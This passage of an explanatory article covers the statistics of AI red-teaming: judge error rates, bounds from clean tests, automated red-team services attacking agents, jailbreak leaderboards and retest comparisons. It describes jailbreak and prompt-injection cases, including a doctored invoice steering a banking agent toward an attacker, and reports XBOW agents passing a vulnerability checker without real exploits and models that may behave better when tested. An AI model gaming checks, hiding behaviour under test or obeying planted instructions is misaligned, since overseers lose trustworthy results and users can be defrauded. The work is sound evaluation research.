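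But many flaws don't expose a secret. Cross-site scripting, for example, makes a website run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. XBOW checks for it by opening the page in an automated browser and looking for a message that the injected code should produce. Its agents found ways to pass this check without exploiting the target. One submitted a web address that produced the message by itself, and the checker accepted it because its developers had forgotten to rule out addresses of that type. About 61% of the vulnerabilities that XBOW reported from a large scan of public software were cross-site scripting or open redirects (links that send visitors on to another site), which it checks with a browser. So the accuracy of most of the findings behind the "zero" depended on how well XBOW had repaired its browser checks, not on canaries.

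A valid canary can also lead to a wrong finding if the access was allowed. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of software for home storage devices, some of which deliberately lets users read any file on the server. In the salary test, the tester's account might belong to a group with permission to see the file, in which case the chatbot would have revealed the code without breaking any rule. A canary, like other oracles, also can't show whether a text is harmful.

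Another way to reach zero is to leave out doubtful cases. Pencheff's *Evidence and cost*, a product page for a chatbot red-teaming tool, describes how the tool first searches each reply for signs of success or refusal. Customers can also switch on a similarity check and a judge model, which the tool applies in that order to unclear replies. The tool reports no finding for any case that remains ambiguous, and "that's how the false-positive rate stays at zero", according to the documentation.

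A tool that reports only the successes it classifies as clear can still produce false positives, because some of those classifications may be wrong. It also misses some real successes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The tool correctly classifies 40 successes and 820 failures, and marks the other 60 successes and 80 failures as ambiguous. If it reports every ambiguous case as a success, it catches all 100 successes but wrongly flags 80 of the 900 failures, a false-positive rate of 8.9%. If it reports none of them, its false-positive rate is zero, but it misses 60% of the successes. The reported attack success rate falls from 18% to 4%, when the true rate is 10%.

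A tool that never reports anything has a false-positive rate of zero, so a claim of "zero false positives" is close to meaningless without a miss rate. A buyer who hears this claim should ask how many cases the tool set aside, and have someone label a sample of them.

Choosing what evidence to require involves the same compromise. Dolan-Gavitt describes two ways to check whether an agent can read any file on a server. The checker can accept a copy of one well-known file, but this lets through more false positives. It can instead require a program that can fetch any file the checker specifies, but this rejects more real flaws because some agents will find a flaw and fail to write the program.

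### How Xint and AWS report their errors

In the related field of automated searches for flaws in source code, two vendors have published error rates in enough detail to examine. These figures cannot replace a chatbot test, but they show how much the choice of measure affects what a reader can conclude.

Xint sells an AI code scanner, and Leano (2026) states in *Xint's False Positive Rate* that the scanner's rate is below 25%. The company's researchers tried to trigger the most severe findings from a scan and counted those they couldn't trigger as false. In scans of three widely used programs, they couldn't trigger 3 of 17, 4 of 21 and 6 of 27 findings. Since the company divided the false findings by all the findings it tested, the figure is a false discovery rate, despite the paper's title. This is more useful than a false-positive rate to a security team deciding whether to act on Xint's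 alerts.

The samples are small, though. Together they contain 13 wrong findings out of 65, or 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 31%. The data are compatible with a long-run rate below 25%, but don't establish one. They also cover only the findings rated most severe. In one scan, Xint flagged 411 possible flaws and the researchers tested the 17 rated critical. Leano acknowledges that error rates may differ at lower severities. Some of the "false" findings may be real flaws that nobody managed to trigger, which would make Xint's rate look worse than it is. Nobody knows how many flaws the programs contain, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many Xint missed.

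A false-positive rate depends heavily on the total used to calculate it. The scan with three wrong findings covered 600,000 lines of code. Dividing by lines instead of findings would give an error rate of 0.0005% instead of 18%, and a vendor could market either figure as its false-positive rate.

For *The state of AI for security*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, built a set of code samples, about half vulnerable and half safe, and asked 12 general-purpose models to classify each one. Because AWS knew the right answers, it could publish false-positive and false-negative rates separately. When asked directly, the models flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples but missed at most about 5% of the vulnerable ones. When AWS asked for proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw, false positives fell and misses rose, which is good evidence that demanding proof can make models miss real flaws.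 GPT-5.4's false-positive rate dropped from 81% to 10%, while its miss rate rose from 1.5% to 34%. No model kept both rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for production use.

AWS's error rates are probably much higher than the same models would have on ordinary code, because AWS discarded samples that models classified easily and designed the safe ones to look dangerous. Its precision figures also depend on the even split between vulnerable and safe samples. Claude Opus 5, under direct questioning, had a false-positive rate of 41.5% and missed 5.2% of the vulnerable samples, so about 70% of its flags were correct. If only one sample in 100 were vulnerable, the same error rates would make about 2% of its flags correct. This calculation requires both rates, which AWS published, so it can't be done with Xint's single figure.

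Both companies have a commercial interest in the results. Xint's own staff measured its product. AWS sells security services, and one of its models was in the test. It has released the samples so that others can run them, but keeps the labels private to prevent cheating.

Leano argues that a false-positive rate of zero is the wrong target, because a tool that reports only what it can reproduce will leave out near-misses and flaws that appear under other settings. The argument is convenient for a vendor whose rate is about 20%, but AWS's results support it.

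### How to check a vendor's figure

A buyer can test a claimed false discovery rate with a random sample of the vendor's findings. The buyer, not the vendor, should draw the sample. People who don't know the tool's verdict then label each case against a written definition of success. The set they label should also include some attempts that the tool didn't flag, because otherwise they would effectively know the verdict already.

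A buyer who checks 300 random findings and sees no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all findings are wrong. If 1% were wrong, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* cases puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. AWS had people review 100 of its labels and they found no mistakes, so up to about 3% of the labels could still have been wrong.

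Most red-team reports don't contain 300 findings. If a report has 12 and all of them hold up, the buyer knows that this report has no wrong findings, but 12 correct findings are still compatible with an error rate as high as 22% in the vendor's future work. A vendor that wants to claim a rate below 1% needs to pool findings from many clients, and those clients should have base rates similar to the buyer's.

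Checking a tool's findings doesn't reveal the successes it missed, so the buyer also needs a large sample of the attempts that the tool called failures. In the example with 100 true successes in 10,000 attempts, FAR.AI's judge would leave 24 successes among 9,696 unflagged attempts. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them about half the time. Even if the sample contained none, it would only show that fewer than 1% of the unflagged attempts were successes, which allows for up to 97 misses.

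After the first round of labels in FAR.AI's validation, reviewers looked again at all 84 attempts on which the judge and the human labeller disagreed. They saw only the request and the reply, so they couldn't favour either side. They reversed 18 of the human labels, which lowered the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% and the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. But they didn't recheck cases on which the judge and the labeller agreed. Rechecking only disagreements can only make a judge look better, because it can remove apparent errors but not find new ones. A fairer check would have included a random sample of the agreements.

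A fixed number of human labels sometimes gives a more precise estimate when used directly than when used to correct a model judge. Lee and colleagues found this for all seven judges they tested on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The same holds when attacks rarely succeed. With FAR.AI's error rates, a true success rate of 1% and 300 randomly chosen attempts to label, correcting the judge would give a margin of error about twice as wide as counting the successes in the sample.

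### What regulators have required

Vendors also have a legal reason to keep evidence for their accuracy claims. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, the tool was 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text, and its underlying model had been tuned only for academic writing.

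The FTC approved a final order against Workado on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and in each of the next three years. The terms in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) also require evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and a public statement describing it within a day of any new claim. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

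CyberScoop reported that Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing. The order binds only that company and concerns AI-text detectors, not red-teaming tools. But the complaint relied on a general ban on deceptive business practices, which also covers red-teaming vendors that advertise error rates they can't support.

An earlier settlement in Texas dealt more directly with undefined measures. Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of seriously false or misleading output) of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were false, misleading or deceptive, and announced the settlement on September 18, 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces denied any violation. It must now disclose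 the meaning of any measure it uses to advertise accuracy, according to another law firm, Troutman (2024). By the rule of thumb above, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors before it could claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

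## What a test that finds nothing shows

One reproduced leak is enough to prove that the salary chatbot has a weakness. A clean result, meaning a test in which no attack succeeded, only puts an upper limit on how often attacks like those the tester tried are likely to succeed, so the chatbot may still have weaknesses.

Suppose each attack drawn from some pool succeeds with probability *p*. Then *n* independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which all *n* attacks would fail only 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is about 3 ÷ *n*, the same rule of three that a buyer can use to check a vendor's findings.

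AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, and the prompts are treated as independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 0.57%, or about one attack in 174. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a flawed system would pass such a test.

| True success rate | 250 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
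|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts passes the 520-prompt test 59% of the time. An attacker whose script makes 5,000 attempts would almost certainly break it.

Small tests can miss higher rates too. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A test of 50 independent, equally strong attempts would find nothing about 5% of the time for Gemini and 49% of the time for Astra.

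The bound assumes that the judge detects every success. If it misses about a quarter of them, as FAR.AI's judge does, the bound for 520 prompts rises from 0.57% to about 0.75%.

A clean result also applies only to the pool the attacks came from. If all 520 attacks are typed questions, it puts no limit on what hostile text in the company's documents could do. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that real people had asked chatbots. On one similarity scale, the test prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.06 with the real questions. This gap makes a clean AdvBench run poor evidence about how often ordinary users will get harmful answers. It doesn't show that the test sets are unlike real attacks, because most real users aren't attackers.

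### How far a clean result should change a buyer's mind

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result with a likelihood ratio. This is the chance of a clean result if the system is risky, divided by the chance of a clean result if it is acceptable:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − risky rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]^*n*

A ratio of 1 means that a clean result was equally likely at either rate, so it is no evidence for one over the other. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more the result favours the acceptable rate. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the risky one because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.

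Suppose a buyer thinks the attack success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A run of 520 prompts with no successful attack is 0.07 times as likely at the 1% rate as at the 0.5% rate, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

Kaur turns this into a table of what a tester may claim after a clean run, and how many independent prompts each claim needs.

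| Claim | Risky rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below some stated bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the risky rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system at the risky rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
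| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Any number of clean prompts supports the first claim, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. Ten clean prompts, for example, show only that the rate is below 26%. The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. A buyer who starts at even odds that the system is safe, and thinks an unsafe launch would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, needs the last row.

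The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions, enough for every claim in the 1% column but only the first two in the 0.1% column. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the practical maximum, and even that many can't halve the odds at a rate of 0.001%. For harms that rare, Kaur argues, developers should stop building bigger prompt sets and look for another kind of evidence.

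These sample sizes depend on the acceptable rate the buyer chooses. If the buyer sets it at zero instead of half the risky rate, the tenfold claim in the 1% column takes 230 prompts instead of 458.

Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure settles whether a system can fail at all, which no clean result can do. When the question is instead whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, one of Kaur's results is that 520 clean prompts carry about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure in 520 prompts. This is consistent with the asymmetry between failures and clean results, because both observations in this comparison favor the lower rate. A system with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate would fail two or three times, so a single failure is also evidence for the safer system.

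To work out a bound from a test that finds nothing, a reader needs to know how many attempts the tester made. Kaur looked at nine public safety documents from AI developers and found exact counts of both failures and attempts for only one measure of harm. Anthropic wrote of Claude Fable 5.1 that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Anthropic rightly claimed only an unsuccessful search, but a reader can't work out a bound from that sentence alone.

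### Similar prompts and adaptive attackers

The formulas apply to independent attempts, but the prompts in a set are seldom independent. Test makers tend to write a few templates and vary each one. A model that resists one version of a template will probably resist another, so the second version adds little information.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a family agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent prompts. With 25 prompts to a family and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and wants published intervals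 to come from a statistical model of the dependence.

The correction can be large for tests that rely on machine-generated variations. The fictional team in Ofcom's exercise had 10,000 prompts, which would give a bound of 0.03% if they were independent. If a language model had generated them from 100 handwritten originals, with the same *ρ* of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 917 independent prompts, and the bound would be 0.33%.

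When testers sample several replies to each prompt, the share of prompts that led to a failure can also be confused with the share of replies that failed. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per reply, even though users receive individual replies.

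Trials have to be counted differently for adaptive attacks. An expert who spends a day on one system chooses each prompt in light of the last answer, so the prompts aren't independent. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed, and nothing carried over from the first. Wrongly treating a hundred failed prompts as independent would give an upper bound of 3%, whereas counting them as one failed campaign gives 95%.

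A single campaign can still be better evidence than thousands of fixed prompts if it is good at telling risky systems from acceptable ones. Kaur imagines a procedure that breaks 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, the likelihood ratio for risky versus acceptable is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. It would take about 4,400 failed fixed prompts to provide equally strong evidence if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of breaking a risky system and a 0.05% chance of breaking an acceptable one. If a second procedure also broke 90% of risky systems but broke 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns in a row would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the first procedure.

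The UK AI Security Institute has found a way past every system it tested, so the way to tell better systems from worse ones is how long its testers need to get in, rather than whether they succeed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reported that for some models this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

To learn how often a procedure breaks risky systems, a tester has to run it on a positive control, a target with known weaknesses. Kaur observes that AI developers routinely build models with known weaknesses but almost never report how often their testers break them. Figures for effort can't replace this success rate. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to keep searching after release. A reader can't convert those hours into a bound without knowing how many separate searches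 they covered and how often such a search succeeds against a model that has a jailbreak.

A positive control can also mislead. If the target detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use, the tester's record on the control will overstate how well the tester can find the target's weaknesses. The success rate against acceptable systems is even harder to measure, and Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit when it is unknown.

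Kaur works for APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security testing and has an interest in arguing that discriminating campaigns beat fixed prompt lists. Anyone can check the arithmetic, which Kaur calls elementary and traces to a 1983 medical paper. The inputs are less reliable, because Kaur assumed the harm rates, invented the campaign figures for illustration, and put eight quite different test sets, including one that measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, on one scale. Kaur also leaves open whether adaptive attacks could find rare failures with much less effort than the formulas imply.

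### What four automated services missed

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the National University of Singapore, provides some evidence on how often testers miss problems. It tested four automated red-teaming services on ten open-source agent applications, including a coding agent, an email assistant and a trading agent. No company funded the work.

The researchers wrote 46 scenarios. Each sets a rule that the agent must keep, such as not disclosing a client's contract details in a group chat, and limits what the attacker can access. After each attack, an oracle checks the messages, orders or other records for a violation. Each service attacked each scenario three times. The researchers restored the application to the same starting state before every run, so each run is something like one of Kaur's campaigns.

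| Service | Verified successes in 138 runs | Scenarios broken at least once, of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 15 |
| Promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 14 |
| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 12 |
| All four together | 134 of 552 (24.3%) | 18 |

A service with a 25% success rate may still be good at its job, because the agents may have resisted the other attacks. Zhou and colleagues did not show that the 28 unbroken scenarios can be broken. A fairer measure is each service's success rate on the 18 scenarios that at least one service broke. On those, PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded in 35 of 54 runs and DeepTeam in 29, so a single run missed a demonstrated weakness 35% of the time for the first three services and 46% of the time for DeepTeam. After all three runs, each service had missed between three and six of the 18. The real miss rates are probably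 higher, because this count leaves out any weakness that all four services missed.

The four services together broke 18 scenarios, only three more than the best service broke alone. All four broke the same 12. Four of the 18 were each broken in only one of the services' twelve combined runs. A scenario with a one-in-twelve chance of being broken per run would remain unbroken after twelve runs 35% of the time, so some of the 28 unbroken scenarios are probably vulnerable too.

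In the main test, Promptfoo tried three times to get a confidential merger memo out of a workplace agent and failed each time. In a separate run that Zhou and colleagues wrote up as a case study, it got all three of the memo's secrets. The two results are consistent, since three failures in three attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

A clean result can also hide a near miss. In one run against a banking assistant, a doctored invoice led the agent to pick the attacker as the payee and ask the user to confirm the payment. The run ended there, and the oracle recorded a failed attack because no money had moved. That was correct under the oracle's definition, but a bank would want to know that the payment would have gone through if the user had carelessly confirmed it.

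Zhou and colleagues also discarded ten invalid or incomplete attempts. A commercial scan needs to do the same. If it counts a timed-out attack as one the system withstood, it overstates how many attacks the system was tested against.

Zhou and colleagues recorded the services' own verdicts separately from the oracle's but published no figures on how often the two disagreed. Their results therefore concern weaknesses that the services failed to exploit, and don't show how many false successes the services would have reported to a client.

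One clean run from one of these services should mildly reassure a buyer. A buyer might start at even odds that an agent has one weakness about as hard to find as the 18 in the study. If every reported success is real and the miss rate is 35% to 46%, a clean run lowers that probability from 50% to between 26% and 32%. Repeating a PyRIT run costs less than two cents in model usage, and three runs cut the miss rate for PyRIT and Dreadnode to 3 in 18.

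The exact rates may not apply to other products, because the target agents ran on small, older models (GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) and the services had to succeed within ten messages or with a single planted text. A newer target might resist more attacks, and a service with a stronger attack model or a bigger budget might find more.

### Random search, expert search and two clean models

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how much the choice of attacks can matter. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which combine in over 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together from the same blocks. They called a combination universal if it met their 75% threshold in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

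| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly an order of magnitude. It is larger than that for Gemini, because the expert had only half as many tries. The share of combinations that worked rose about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. A tester who tried 100 of the random combinations on Gemini would have had a 16% chance of finding nothing, compared with about 0.2% for a tester who tried ten of the expert's.

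Random search and the expert did best in the same fields, so random search located the weak spots but badly understated how weak they were.

The clean results for Claude and GPT are better evidence than most because the same toolkit broke Grok and Gemini many times. Those two served as positive controls, so a faulty toolkit can't explain why it found nothing in Claude and GPT. But zero successes in 1,000 random combinations only shows that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations work. A pool of 100 million could still contain up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

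The test also counts only universal jailbreaks, so a model can have many that work on 70% of requests and still score zero. To save money, the researchers dropped any combination that failed on more than half of the eight requests in its first screening for a field, which will occasionally have removed a good one.

All the attacks were static: the tester fixed them in advance and didn't adapt them to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but noted that these can work where static ones fail. For example, FAR.AI's test also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute had found one that drew out prohibited cyber content on every malicious query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tests were months apart and OpenAI may have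 changed its safeguards in between, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, they show why a clean result needs to be reported with its date and a description of the attacks.

FAR.AI also converted its clean results into cost estimates. For a model in which it found no universal jailbreak, it estimated that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists. The estimate starts from the rule of three, under which zero successes are compatible with an expected count of up to three. The researchers assumed an expected count of three and calculated what an attacker would pay, on average, to test combinations in random order until one proved reliable.

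Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend $14,200, but that figure is an average, so the claim is too strong. At the assumed success rate, an attacker who spent a tenth as much would have nearly a 10% chance of succeeding. The figure also applies to someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools, and an expert might need far fewer tries. It can't be used to rank the models in which the test found nothing, because it is the same for every such model and field, including Grok and Gemini on biological weapons.

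FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the result for the two strongest models "not a certificate of safety". In the Minimal Standard published alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI asks developers to make sure that no known or easily found version of these static jailbreaks works reliably in the five fields. Failing is damaging because it shows that the model can be broken with mostly public techniques that other developers already block. A model that passes has withstood one family of attacks, but it could still fall to an adaptive attack or cause a kind of harm that the standard doesn't cover.

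### Testing the tester with planted flaws

Most buyers don't have a model like Grok to use as a control, but they can make one by planting flaws in a copy of their own system. For the salary chatbot, someone outside the testing team could set up ten files with the wrong permissions, ten documents containing hostile instructions that the chatbot will obey, and ten tools that accept requests from unauthorized users. The testers wouldn't be told how many flaws there are or where to find them.

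If the tester finds 24 of the 30 planted flaws, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 92%. If the tester then finds nothing in the real chatbot, a buyer who started from even odds that it has one flaw of this sort can lower that probability to 17%, assuming an 80% detection rate and no false alarms. The probability would be 28% at the low end of the interval and 7% at the high end. The trial therefore supports a moderately strong conclusion, and most of the doubt about its strength comes from having planted only 30 flaws. If the tester had found all 30, the buyer could be 95% confident that the detection rate is above 90%.

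The overall detection rate can hide a weakness in finding one type of flaw. If the tester found every bad permission and every hostile document but only four of the ten faulty tools, the overall rate would still be 80%, but a clean result on the tools would mean much less than a clean result on the documents. The buyer should ask for the count by type, though even a tester that found ten out of ten could still miss about a quarter of such flaws.

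The detection rate holds only for flaws like the planted ones. People plant flaws they can think of, and testers tend to search the same way, so both may overlook the same unusual route into the system. Planted flaws are also often cruder than those that arise by accident. If the buyer's 30 flaws were easier to find than real ones, the detection rate for real flaws would be lower than 80%, and planting more flaws of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting the overestimate.

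Giving the tester a second copy of the system, with the planted flaws removed, helps measure false alarms. Any removed flaw that the tester reports in that copy is a false alarm, and the share reported gives an estimate of the success rate against acceptable systems, which Kaur found hard to determine. Buyers who don't want to build their own flaws could ask a vendor to attack the 18 GreyZone scenarios that the services broke. But GreyZone is public, so a vendor may have tuned its product to those scenarios, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how the product will perform on an unfamiliar system.

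## Comparing scores between systems, vendors and dates

Vendors often quote attack success rates to support comparisons such as "safer than competitor X" or "risk cut by 60% after our fixes". A gap between two rates can come from differences between the tests as easily as from differences between the systems.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft set out two conditions for a fair comparison in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. First, the two scores must estimate quantities that make sense to compare. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. Second, each score must measure its quantity accurately, which would not happen in a trial that overlooked more deaths in one group than in the other.

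### How the number of tries changes the score

When one success is enough to count a goal as achieved, extra tries raise the score even if the attack is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a published comparison of two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method scored 0.89 and the older one 0.31, and the new method's developers concluded that it was more effective. But they sampled 392 replies per goal for the new method (8 at each of 49 settings) and only one for the older method. If a request has a 1% chance of success per reply, 392 independent replies have a 98% chance of including at least one success. The two scores therefore don't show which method is better.

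Sending the same request many times can be a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The published comparison had allowed its jailbreaks about 50 tries each but the unaltered requests only one. It reported success rates of 88% for the best jailbreak and 31% for no jailbreak. Different judges scored the 83% and 88% results, and the repeated-request test used a very high temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's replies are). Even so, the extra tries may explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage.

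The effect also appears at an ordinary temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2. A model judge using StrongREJECT's rubric counted no successes with one reply per request, and a success for 50% of the requests with 100 replies each. An informal check by hand put the second figure at about 42%.

Changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed one attack a single reply per goal and another up to 25, the attacks scored 32% and 64%, respectively. When both were limited to five replies, the scores became 66% and 16%. The new limit also cut the second attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

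The right number of tries to test depends on the buyer's service. A service that locks accounts after ten refused requests can reasonably focus on the success rate within ten tries, but one that lets anonymous users try all day can't. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the numbers of tries before the test and reporting the success rate at each. Testers may be able to estimate results for the longest series without running it in full. In one case in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), a method that used 200 tries per request predicted that an attack would need 466 tries to reach a 95% success rate, and it needed 484.

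### Prompts and judges that distort a comparison

Two tests with the same number of tries can measure different things if their prompts differ. The 160 "harmful" requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. A model that correctly answers the allowed requests gets a worse safety score.

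Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In the earlier example of two equally vulnerable systems, the judge's errors alone produced scores of 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that found a similar problem. Two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. A vendor comparing two products should therefore publish the judge's error rates on each.

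The judge's temperature also affects success rates. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, collected ten verdicts from a judge on each attack. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when all ten verdicts had to be "harmful" instead of just one. With the judge's temperature at zero, the rates didn't fall. For one attack, the ten-verdict rate was 86% at temperature zero and 32% at temperature one. Monteuuis and colleagues consider single-verdict rates inflated, but the stricter rule also discards real successes on which the judge's verdicts vary. The attacks ranked in the same order under both rules, so a ranking from one test may still be valid even when its percentages can't be compared with another vendor's.

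### "Safer than competitor X"

FAR.AI's leaderboard is an example of a sound comparison because Timm and colleagues used the same attacks, threshold and judge for every model. Under random search, finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap too large to be chance. This is good evidence that Grok was easier to break with those attacks in July 2026.

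A claim that one model is safer than another may be true only in some fields. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer version had as many or more in each of the other four fields, including cyberattacks.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The two attack methods used on all three succeeded in 5.76% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used the same model to write the attack prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so those two scores are comparable. Franco tested Fable 5.1 months later with a newer attacker model, so the rise from 2.72% to 8.19% could reflect a weaker target, a stronger attacker or both.

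Franco's study also shows how much a preliminary judge can distort a comparison. A quick scorer flagged possible successes during each attack, and a panel of five models then rechecked them. For one attack method, the panel confirmed 54% of the flags against Opus 4.8 and 94% of those against Fable 5.1. The confirmed success rates were almost equal, at 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1. These figures imply that the quick scorer's rates were about 15.7% and 9.3%, which would have made Fable 5.1 look much safer.

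### "Risk cut by 60% after our fixes"

A 60% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%, and the smaller fall takes a much larger test to detect. The usual formula for the number of prompts needed on each version, with success rates *p*₁ before the fixes and *p*₂ after, is:

prompts per version = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.645 gives the test at most a 5% chance of reporting an improvement that didn't happen. The 0.842 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 3,679 prompts per version, as Kaur reports. A test that also checks whether the rate has worsened needs 4,670. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting the fall is 22.6%.

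By the same formula, detecting a 60% cut in the attack success rate takes about 220 prompts per version if the rate starts at 10%, and about 2,400 if it starts at 1%. Suppose a vendor tries 100 prompts on each version and the number that succeed drops from 10 to 4. If the fixes had no effect, a drop at least that large would still happen about 8% of the time.

These figures assume that each version is tested on its own independent set of prompts. Running the same prompts on both can reduce the number needed, because differences between prompts no longer add noise. About 1,350 prompts would be enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% in the best case, where the fixes cause no new failures and each prompt always gives the same result when rerun on the same version.

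A judge's errors can also hide most of a real fall. With FAR.AI's judge, a true fall from 1% to 0.4% would appear as a fall of only 15%, from about 3.0% to 2.6%.

Many retests replay only the prompts that succeeded the first time, which biases the result in the vendor's favour. If a tester replays 50 successful prompts and 20 still work, the vendor could report a 60% cut in successful attacks. But if each prompt had a 40% chance of working on each attempt, about 20 would be expected to succeed again without any fix.

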